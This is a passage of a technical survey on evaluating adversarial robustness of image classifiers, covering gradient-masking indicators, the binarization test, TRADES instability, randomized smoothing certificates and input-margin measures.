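Two of the indicators need a threshold. For unstable predictions, the tester draws $s = 100$ random points within a distance of 0.001 from the image and computes

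$$V(x) = \min\Big(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\Big),$$

where $L_0$ is the loss at the image and $L_i$ the loss at the $i$-th random point. The average value was above 0.4 for two defences with noisy gradients and close to zero for the others, so any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would have given the same verdicts. For incomplete optimization, the tester records the best loss found so far at every step. The indicator triggers if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the whole improvement.

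The order of the checks saves computation. The tester computes the first two indicators on about ten images before the main attack, since either fault would make a full run pointless. After the main attack, the tester checks for silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure, then repairs the attack and repeats it on any affected images. If the attack still fails and no indicator has triggered, the tester runs it on another ten images with no limit on how much it can change them.

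Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven defences with faulty evaluations, using 100 images for each. One defence, an ensemble of deliberately different networks, had been tested with only ten PGD steps. The incomplete-optimization indicator triggered on every image, and increasing the attack to 100 steps reduced robust accuracy from 48% to 0%. Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, triggered four indicators. Repairing the attack reduced its robust accuracy from 67% to 9%, but two indicators still triggered on some images, so the true figure may be lower.

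Silent success was a new finding. The standard PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point of the search even when an earlier one had fooled the model, so many existing evaluations may have counted vulnerable images as robust.

The indicators also detected failures in attacks that need no tuning. On a defence that detects and rejects suspicious inputs, robust accuracy was 3% under APGD-CE and 68% under APGD-DLR. The unconstrained-failure indicator triggered for APGD-DLR, so a tester who had run only that attack would have been warned of the failure.

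However, the unconstrained-failure indicator may raise an alarm even when the measured robust accuracy is about right. It triggered on all six published robust models that Pintor and colleagues tested with the two APGD attacks, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But Gomes ran ordinary PGD without a limit against three of these models, those of Carmon, Wu and Sehwag and their colleagues, and reduced all three to 0% accuracy. The alarms on those three therefore probably came from a poor unlimited search rather than a fault in the models. For the Carmon model, the two APGD attacks had measured 59% and 55% robust accuracy at 8/255, close to the 57% that Gomes found with AutoAttack. A tester who gets this alarm should try another attack before rejecting the robust accuracy.

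If the procedure finds no faults, the tester has ruled out only the known ones. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which cannot show that a program has no bugs. The procedure also applies beyond image classifiers. It found three faults in an evaluation of a Windows malware detector, and none in evaluations of an Android malware detector and a speech classifier.

### Measuring whether the attack converged

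PGD has converged when no further step would raise the loss. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) measures how far an attack is from that state. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, use it to track gradient masking during training. For an attacked image $x^k$ and its loss gradient $g$, the FOSC value is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\langle x + \delta - x^k,\ g \big\rangle = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - \big\langle x^k - x,\ g \big\rangle .$$

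The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The first expression estimates how much the loss could still rise if the attack moved to the best point within the budget, treating the gradient as constant. The second follows because the best move changes every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient.

For an image with two pixel values, a budget of 0.03 and a gradient of $(3, -1)$, the best possible change is $(0.03, -0.03)$, which would raise the loss by an estimated 0.12. If the attack has moved both values up by 0.03, the estimated increase is only $0.09 - 0.03 = 0.06$. FOSC is the difference, $0.12 - 0.06 = 0.06$, which the attack could still gain by moving the second value from the top of its range to the bottom.

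A FOSC value of zero can mean either that the attack has moved every pixel value as far as it should or that the gradient is zero. A saturated softmax, like those in the ballot classifiers, therefore gives a perfect FOSC score even though the attack has not changed the image, so the tester should check for zero gradients first. FOSC also grows in proportion to the gradient, so a threshold that suits one model may not suit another.

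Step-wise gradient cosine similarity (SGCS) measures whether the attack keeps receiving the same directions. At each of its $k$ steps, the tester records the signs of the gradient, $s_i = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x^i))$, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of different steps:

$$\mathrm{SGCS} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \cos(s_i, s_j).$$

The result is then averaged over the images. If no gradient value is zero, the cosine for two steps is the share of pixel values where the gradient signs agree minus the share where they disagree. Agreement on 75% of the values gives a cosine of 0.5. A low SGCS means the gradient keeps changing direction as the attack moves, which makes a short search unreliable.

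### Two TRADES runs that differ only in their random seed

TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training. Its training loss includes a penalty, weighted by β, for differences between the model's predicted probabilities on a clean image and on its attacked copy. This penalty resembles logit pairing, so TRADES could in principle produce the same kind of masking.

Li and colleagues found that it sometimes does. They trained the same network twice on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, changing only the random seed. Both runs used β = 3 and a budget of 8/255. The table gives each model's accuracy. The PGD figures come from the validation images used to choose which saved version of each model to keep.

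| Accuracy (%) | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| PGD, ten steps | 24.4 | 28.7 |
| APGD-CE | 23.9 | 19.2 |
| APGD-DLR | 21.3 | 18.9 |
| FAB | 21.7 | 19.2 |
| Square | 24.3 | 12.2 |
| AutoAttack | 20.3 | 10.4 |

A developer who looked only at clean accuracy and PGD would choose the unstable model, which is about half as robust as the other. The problem is visible in the results for Square, a black-box attack. It did no better than AutoAttack's gradient attacks in the regular run, but clearly beat all of them in the unstable run. Pintor and colleagues report that RobustBench now flags a model when Square finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks.

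To find out how often this happens, Li and colleagues trained ten models at each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten on CIFAR-100.

| Batch size | Learning rate | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
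| 128 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 512 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A low β always produced masking in these experiments. At β = 3, small batches and high learning rates each made masking more common. Even where none of the ten runs was unstable, the true rate of instability could still be about one in four, so each model still needs to be tested even when β is high.

The number of classes seems to matter too. With a batch size of 256 and β = 1, one of six CIFAR-10 runs was unstable, compared with all ten CIFAR-100 runs. At β = 1, all three runs that lowered the learning rate during training were still unstable, with an average robust accuracy of 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

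FOSC and SGCS revealed the fault during training. In the unstable run, accuracy under PGD fluctuated only slightly, but both measures changed sharply in the same epoch (one pass through the training images). At times the model classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, as in catastrophic overfitting. Some runs later recovered without intervention.

Li and colleagues used FOSC to repair training. Whenever it exceeded a threshold, they added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, and they never saved a model from an epoch with a high value. On the seeds that had failed before, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs. FOSC takes little extra computation because validation already produces the attacked images. It is also worth recording because a developer who keeps the version with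 the highest PGD accuracy may otherwise be selecting the one with the worst masking.

Gradient alignment is harder to interpret on its own, because it can be low even in an undefended model that PGD breaks easily. Gomes measured the cosine similarity between the changes made by FGSM and PGD, and found 0.72 for a model trained with PGD, 0.07 for one with catastrophic overfitting, and 0.06 for an undefended ResNet-18. Gomes also warns that the values depend on the network design, so a tester needs a robust model of the same design for comparison.

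High alignment doesn't show how robust a model is. In a small study of clothing images, Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) found similar alignment patterns in adversarially trained models with very different robust accuracies. Alignment measures help the tester judge whether an attack's search went well, but the tester still needs the attack's result to judge the model.

### Planting an adversarial example

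All the checks so far look for symptoms of a weak attack. Zimmermann and colleagues instead test the attack on a problem with a known answer. Their binarization test changes the model so that every image tested has an adversarial example within the budget, and then checks whether the attack can find one. For a standard network, the test works as follows:

1. Choose a test image. Draw random points around it, some well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its edge.
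2. Pass the image and these points through the network without its last layer, and record the features that come out. This part of the network, the feature extractor, stays unchanged.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes. The image and the inner points belong to the first class, and the edge points to the second. If the layer cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the original model's, because unusually large or small scores can make an attack fail.
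5. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the image. Record whether it finds a point that the classifier puts in the second class.
6. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries, and record whether any of them succeeds.

Every edge point is an adversarial example for the new classifier, so an attack that finds none has failed. The attack's test score is the share of images on which it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95. The score must also be well above that of random search, because otherwise the planted examples may have been easy to find.

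The tester can make the test harder by training the new layer on more inner points or by moving its decision boundary closer to the edge points. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack never reaches that success rate, it fails the test. If it does, comparing it with random search shows whether that version was still hard enough to be informative.

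Their experiments with a defence by Mustafa and colleagues show why the test's difficulty matters. The original PGD attack had left the defence with 32.3% robust accuracy, APGD 8.2%, and FAB 0.7%. As the test became harder, the scores of PGD, APGD and random search fell, while FAB kept a perfect score.

For models that also detect and reject suspicious inputs, the test needs two versions, and an attack must pass both. In the first, the planted examples must escape the detector. In the second, the attacker has to find an example that the detector rejects, which exposes attacks that ignore the detector.

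Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, all with $\ell_\infty$ budgets, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences but not the other two, so the other two show whether the test can reveal a problem that nobody has found.

The first was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. Its original attack scored 0.04, so it missed the planted example on 96% of the images. The low score led the researchers to a programming error in the evaluation code, which let the network's normalization layers keep updating and so changed the model during the attack. After they froze these layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the test score rose to 1.0 and robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

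The second defence, by Yang and colleagues, used a detector that the original attack ignored. That attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions of the test. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One was of a defence by Sen and colleagues. The attack program worked, but it was set to move images away from the model's predicted class instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The binarization test cannot detect this error, because the modified classifier always classifies the unaltered image correctly. The other was of Feature Scatter, the defence that also showed few warning signs. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of its planted examples, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

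An attack must therefore pass this test to be credible, but passing is not sufficient. The real model's adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones, and the test doesn't cover mistakes in how the evaluation uses the attack. If the attack fails the test, the defence may still be robust, but there is no longer a reason to believe the reported accuracy.

An attack can fail the test and still greatly lower a defence's robust accuracy. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences scored below 0.95, so stronger attacks probably exist. One of the four, against the defence by Zhang and Xu, came from AutoAttack. This defence kept 36% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the low score makes it more likely that part of that 36% also comes from the attack missing adversarial inputs that exist.

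### Automated tools

Several newer tools automate parts of this work. Adaptive AutoAttack searches over many combinations of attacks, settings and losses. Pintor and colleagues report that it outperforms AutoAttack by some margin but needs much more computation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench, which helps testers choose an attack. It runs existing implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best result. Since popular libraries have contained faulty versions of PGD, the choice of implementation can matter as much as the choice of method.

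*Auto-ART* describes a tool that computes FOSC before running any compute-heavy attack and flags models that may be masking their gradients. Its single author reports that 92% of the flagged cases did involve masking. That figure covers only flagged models, so a tester can't use it to estimate how many gradient-masking models the tool would miss. Nobody else appears to have confirmed the figure yet.

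Language models can also write attacks, with mixed success. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested AI agents on published defences. The best agent broke 18 of 24 defences whose code had been written as a teaching exercise, but only 9 of 51 defences in the original researchers' code. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so current agents could probably break more of the second group. The gap in success rates still shows how much of the difficulty lies in working with untidy research code.

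### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence from 2024, shows why a tester may still need to build an attack by hand. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise, and classifies the result with features from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax then combines the layers' scores by adjusting them so that no single layer or class dominates, and taking the third-highest score for each class.

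The defence looked promising. Its designers claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. When they ran an unlimited attack from a blank image towards a class such as "cat", it produced recognizable cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were informative enough to guide an attack.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first plotted the loss around an image along two perpendicular axes, one pointing towards an adversarial example and the other in a random direction. The surface was covered in sharp spikes, with many places where a gradient search could get stuck. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother, though one large trap remained. Averaging over many random choices also removed most of the spikes. Randomness was therefore a major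 cause of the masking, and averaging was a remedy.

They then ran the binarization test with the original evaluation code. The attack found the planted example 60% of the time, far below the 95% that Zimmermann and colleagues require.

Zhang and colleagues built a stronger attack from known methods. They replaced CrossMax with a simple average, created adversarial examples for this easier target, and used them against the model with CrossMax. They also averaged gradients over the random choices, took more steps and changed the loss. The table shows how each addition affected robust accuracy at 8/255, on 100 images from each dataset. The models were trained with the designers' published code, which gives a lower CIFAR-10 figure than the 72% in the original paper.

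| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD through the model without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this attack and a similar one based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Removing CrossMax strengthened the attack on CIFAR-10 more than any other single change, but it requires the tester to understand the defence. AutoAttack could not make this change because it applies the same procedure to every model. The recognizable cat images were poor evidence of robustness. Robust models often have gradients that people can interpret, but models with very little robustness can have them too.

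The first version of the re-evaluation also had a serious error. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's change from the output of the previous stage instead of from the original image, so the final changes could be ten times larger than the budget allowed. Attacks that exceed the budget can make measured robust accuracy too low, whereas a weak attack that stays within it can only make the measurement too high. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images to disk and using a separate program to check them against the original data and the original model.

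## Measuring how far inputs lie from the decision boundary

An attack that passes these checks gives a credible robust accuracy at one budget but doesn't show how the model would do at a slightly larger one. A tester needs the input margin of each image to find that out. Croce and Hein note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) that computing this margin exactly is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact methods are limited to networks with about 100,000 activations (the values a network computes internally for one input). Ngnawé and colleagues still gave the same limit in 2024.

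Testers can instead bound the margin from above by the distance at which an attack succeeds, and from below by the distance that a proof guarantees. Suppose a tester examines 1,000 correctly classified images at a perturbation size of 8/255. An attack breaks 450 of them, and a proof shows that another 300 are robust. The true robust accuracy on these images is then between 30% and 55%. Settling the remaining 250 requires a better attack or a tighter proof.

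### Upper bounds from minimum-distance attacks

A minimum-distance attack, such as AutoAttack's FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), searches for the closest adversarial example. PGD often finds examples at the edge of the perturbation budget, so their distances from the original input are poor upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary.

FAB treats the classifier as linear near the current point. For a linear classifier, the distance from $x$ to the boundary between its class $c$ and another class $l$ is exactly

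$$d_l(x) = \frac{|f_c(x) - f_l(x)|}{\|\nabla f_c(x) - \nabla f_l(x)\|_q}.$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the denominator is the sum of the absolute sensitivities of the gap to each pixel value. If the gap is 2 and this sum is 40, the distance is 0.05. The formula resembles the guaranteed distance $\gamma/L$, but it uses the slope at one point instead of the steepest slope in a neighbourhood. For a neural network it gives only an estimate, which can be too high or too low.

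The attack then works as follows:

1. Estimate the distance to every other class and choose the nearest one.
2. Find two points on the estimated boundary, the one nearest the current point and the one nearest the original image, while keeping every pixel value in its permitted range.
3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, and slightly beyond it to make crossing the boundary more likely.
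4. If the model misclassifies the new point, record it if it is the closest so far, then move a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continue.
5. At the end, search the straight line between the original image and the best point for the place where the prediction changes.

DeepFool, an older attack, also follows the linear estimate, but it doesn't pull the search back towards the original image. It reaches the boundary quickly, but often at a point further from the original image than necessary.

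One run of FAB gives a distance for every image, and so an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each budget. Croce and Hein also prove that multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change FAB's result, so FAB avoids the problem with large scores that can stop PGD.

FAB can still give misleading results under other kinds of masking. In the unstable TRADES run, accuracy was seven points higher under FAB than under Square, so FAB missed an adversarial example within the budget for at least 7% of the images. Croce and Hein themselves warn that existing attacks sometimes "drastically overestimate" the smallest distance.

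More restarts help, because each begins at a new random point and the tester keeps the closest adversarial example. A second attack of a different design also helps. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes one called boundary projection, which reaches the boundary quickly and then moves along it to reduce the distance from the original image. The tester then keeps the smaller of the two distances for each image, which can lower the upper bound but not raise it.

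### Lower bounds from a Lipschitz constant

The guaranteed distance $\gamma/L$ is one lower bound on an input's distance from the decision boundary. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits this bound for $\ell_2$ changes to Tsuzuku and colleagues. It is hard to find an $L$ that is both proven and small.

Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, describe the easiest way to bound a network's slope, which is to multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. Ten layers with a factor of 2 each give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. An image with a logit margin of 10 is then guaranteed to be only about 0.01 from the decision boundary in $\ell_2$ distance, which is of little use when researchers commonly test at 0.5. The true slope may be far smaller, because the direction one layer stretches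 most is usually not the direction the next layer stretches most. Cohen and colleagues call such whole-network bounds "very loose" for networks flexible enough to be useful.

A designer can make the bound more useful during training. Wu and Yu add a penalty that pushes each layer's factor towards 1, which keeps the product small. For a network someone else has already trained, the bound will often leave most images undecided.

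### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier $g$ from any base classifier $f$, which avoids the need to bound a network's slope. Given an image, the smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to predict after we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ returns the most common class, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ keeps its prediction for every change with an $\ell_2$ length below

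$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two values are 2.326 and −2.326, so the certified radius is $0.25 \times 4.652 \approx 1.16$.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would be easiest to fool, given that it returns the top class with probability $p_A$. When there are two classes, this worst case is a classifier whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's change $\delta$. After the change, its probability of returning the top class is

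$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

With the numbers above, a change of length 1 reduces this probability from 99% to 63%, and a change of length 1.16 reduces it to 50%, where the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can prove a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. A smoothed network may still be more robust than its certificate guarantees, because its boundary need not have the worst possible shape.

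Many implementations replace $p_B$ with $1 - p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version certifies nothing when $p_A$ is below one half, even if every other class is much less likely. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.45$ and $p_B = 0.20$, the full formula still gives a radius of 0.18.

The certificate applies only to $g$, not to $f$. Up to 1% of the noisy copies in the example may be misclassified, and one of them could be an adversarial example for $f$ at a distance of 0.01 from the original image. Anyone who certifies $g$ and then deploys $f$ to save computation has no guarantee. An attack on $f$ also gives no upper bound for $g$, so a tester who builds the bracket from FAB distances for the base network and smoothing radii has measured two different classifiers. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025),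 in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, add noise to the network's weights as well, and their guarantee covers the resulting vote over many noisy networks.

Smoothing also reduces clean accuracy, because the base network has to learn to classify very noisy images. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical $\ell_2$ length of about 28, which is 24 times the certified radius of 1.16. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with a model whose clean accuracy was 67%, and 12% at a radius of 3.0 with a model whose clean accuracy was 44%.

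*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that as the noise level $\sigma$ increases, certified radii first grow and then shrink. If a class occupies only a narrow region, heavy noise sends most copies of its images into neighbouring regions, and the smoothed classifier may stop predicting that class. Choosing $\sigma$ separately for each image to avoid this can make the certified radius invalid, because an attacker's altered image could receive a different $\sigma$ from the original. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives an example of this for one such method.

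Comparing a smoothing certificate with other results also requires checking the norm. An $\ell_2$ radius of 1.16 covers every $\ell_\infty$ change up to $1.16/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.021$ on a CIFAR-10 image, or about 5.3/255. That is below the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Testers instead run the base network on many noisy copies of the input, commonly 100,000, and use a lower estimate of $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, this estimate is slightly below 1, which limits the certified radius to about $3.8\sigma$. Certified accuracy is zero beyond that radius because of the limited number of samples, whether or not adversarial examples exist there.

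### The case against average certified radius

Many papers on smoothing summarise their results with the average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over the test set, counting each misclassified image as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should stop using it.

They first show that a useless classifier can have a high ACR. Take two classes of equal size and $\sigma = 1$. One classifier always predicts the first class. It is wrong on half the images, but on the other half the noise never changes its answer. A second classifier is right on every image, with $p_A = 0.9$. Which has the higher ACR depends on how many noisy copies the tester uses:

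| Noisy copies per image | Always the first class | Right on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 copies the useless classifier stays ahead, and with enough copies its ACR grows without limit.

The radius rises very steeply as $p_A$ approaches 1. With $\sigma = 1$, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7 to its radius. Raising $p_A$ from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image adds the same amount, even though it also corrects a wrong prediction.

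Sun and colleagues then tested whether this bias could account for published progress. They took the simplest training method, which adds Gaussian noise to the training images, and changed it to favour easy images. They discarded hard images partway through training, sampled easy ones more often, and searched for noise that still fooled the network on those easy images. The table compares the result with earlier methods on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$. The last four columns give certified accuracy, the percentage of images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

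| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Favouring easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

The method that favours easy images has the highest ACR but the lowest accuracy at radius 0. This matters because researchers have often used ACR to decide which method is best. Sun and colleagues examined ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that customised their models and claimed the best results, and found that seven based the claim on ACR alone.

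The objection is convincing against ranking models by ACR, but some of the gains in ACR were real. CAT-RS certifies 38.5% of images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 23.7% for plain Gaussian noise, so it is the better choice for anyone who needs protection at that radius. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress at large radii.

They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, with $\sigma$ chosen separately for each. At a radius of 0.5, CAT-RS certifies 58.8% of images with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 50.5% with $\sigma = 0.5$, but at a radius of 1.0 it certifies none with $\sigma = 0.25$. To compare models tested with different numbers of noisy copies, they suggest publishing the distribution of $p_A$ over the test set. One model is better than another for any number of copies if, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of its images has a $p_A$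 at or above that threshold.

### Reporting the whole distribution of margins

No single number, including robust accuracy at one budget, describes the whole distribution of margins. The table shows this with three invented models that classify every unaltered image correctly. Model A has half its margins at 1/255 and half at 9/255. Model B has half at 7/255 and half at 20/255. Model C has three quarters at 2/255 and one quarter at 48/255. In the table, margins are in units of 1/255, and the median of an evenly split set is the midpoint between its two values.

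| Model | Minimum | Median | Average | Robust accuracy at 6/255 | At 8/255 | At 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| B | 7 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 13.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A and B would score the same if tested only at 8/255, although B is much more robust at both other budgets. B and C have the same average, although most of C's images fail at a quarter of the usual budget.

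Plotting robust accuracy against the budget shows all of this at once. The median margin is roughly the budget at which the curve falls to 50%. The average margin is the area under the curve, if misclassified images count as zero. For model B, the curve stays at 100% up to 7/255 and at 50% from there to 20/255, so the area is $7 + 0.5 \times 13 = 13.5$. The area gives a gain at 40/255 the same weight as a gain at 4/255, even if the threat model doesn't allow changes as large as 40/255.

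A run of FAB gives the distances for the whole curve, and a certificate for the same model gives a second curve below it. The true curve lies between them. Both curves depend only on the distance to the nearest error, but Ngnawé and colleagues point out that two images at the same distance from the boundary may have very different amounts of unsafe space around them.

### Minimum margin, average margin and class stability

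The minimum margin depends on a single image, which may be mislabelled or atypical. Ordinary training still tends to increase it, at least for simple models. Soudry and colleagues showed that when a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on a linear classifier moves towards the boundary with the largest minimum margin.

Wu and Yu examined how the average margin changes in the meantime. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. This is a linear classifier that tests the sign of $w^\top x$, so the $\ell_2$ distance from an input to the boundary is exactly $|w^\top x|/\|w\|$, and the result doesn't depend on the quality of an attack. The minimum margin rose throughout training, but the average margin on both the training and test images fell sharply in the first few epochs and continued to fall after the training error had reached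 zero.

The geometry of a linear classifier explains how this can happen. Let $y = \pm 1$ be the class label of an image $x$, and let $m$ be the average of $yx$ over the training images. If a classifier with weight vector $w$ gets every image right, its average margin is $w^\top m / \|w\|$, which is largest when $w$ points in the same direction as $m$. Increasing the margin of a few difficult images near the boundary may require turning $w$ away from $m$, which brings most images closer to the boundary.

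Wu and Yu conclude that the average margin is a better guide to robustness than the minimum, though they note that the two would not conflict on a highly symmetric dataset. A few very distant images can dominate the average, so their training method rewards larger distances only up to a cap.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, call the average over the whole data distribution class stability, and use it to study how robustness depends on model size. They write the input margin in the $\ell_2$ norm as

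$$h_f(x) = \inf\{\|x - z\|_2 : f(z) \ne f(x)\},$$

and the class stability of the classifier as its expected value, $S(f) = \mathbb{E}[h_f(x)]$. Here $f$ is the classifier's final decision, so rescaling the scores leaves $S(f)$ unchanged.

Class stability does not depend on whether the predictions are correct. A misclassified image far from any boundary raises it as much as a correctly classified image at the same distance. A classifier that always returns the same class has no boundary, so its class stability is infinite, much like the useless classifier in the ACR example. Class stability should therefore be reported with clean accuracy. Wu and Yu's average margin has the same problem, since it also uses the plain distance.

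To estimate class stability, a tester can run a minimum-distance attack in the $\ell_2$ norm on a random sample of test images and average the distances. With 1,000 images and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error from sampling is about 0.013. The attack usually introduces a larger error, because every distance it finds is an upper bound on the true distance. Adding images doesn't reduce this bias. Averaging guaranteed distances on the same images gives a lower estimate. Neither average is comparable with an $\ell_\infty$ budget such as 8/255.

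### When the logit margin can replace the input margin

Running FAB on every image takes far too long for a system that has to judge new inputs as they arrive. Ngnawé and colleagues asked when the logit margin, which is much faster to compute, can be used to identify the images that an attacker could alter to make the classifier wrong.

They call a model margin-consistent if the two margins put all inputs in the same order. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

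$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{in}}(x_2) \iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{out}}(x_2),$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the input margin and $d_{\text{out}}$ the logit margin. They prove that this is exactly the condition under which, for every budget, some threshold on the logit margin perfectly separates robust from vulnerable inputs. If two inputs are in opposite orders, a budget between their input margins makes one robust and the other vulnerable, and any logit threshold that flags the vulnerable one also flags the robust one.

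A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee that an image with a larger logit margin also has a larger input margin. Suppose $L = 200$ per unit of $\ell_\infty$ distance. One image has an input margin of 4/255 and a logit margin of 3, and another has an input margin of 12/255 and a logit margin of 1. The bound allows logit margins of up to 3.1 and 9.4 for these images, so both satisfy it, but the image with the larger logit margin is easier to fool. This is possible because the Lipschitz constant only sets an upper limit on the logit margin at a given distance, so an image far from the boundary can still have a small logit margin.

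Real models are never perfectly consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured agreement with the Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.8 means that 90% of image pairs are in the same order in both rankings. They tested 32 adversarially trained models, using FAB to estimate the input margins. To check these estimates, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had a FAB distance above 8/255 to the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed on average by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, so the distances were reasonably accurate at that budget.

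For 30 of the 32 models, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85. On these models, a threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust ones. The results were similar for ten models trained against $\ell_2$ changes and five trained on ImageNet.

The two exceptions, both on CIFAR-10, had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. Catching 95% of the vulnerable images meant also flagging about 83% of the robust ones, so the logit margin is nearly useless as a filter for these models. Both were trained with methods designed to enlarge input margins, one by Ding and colleagues and the other by Xu and colleagues. The Xu model had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 models, so poor margin consistency doesn't imply poor robustness.

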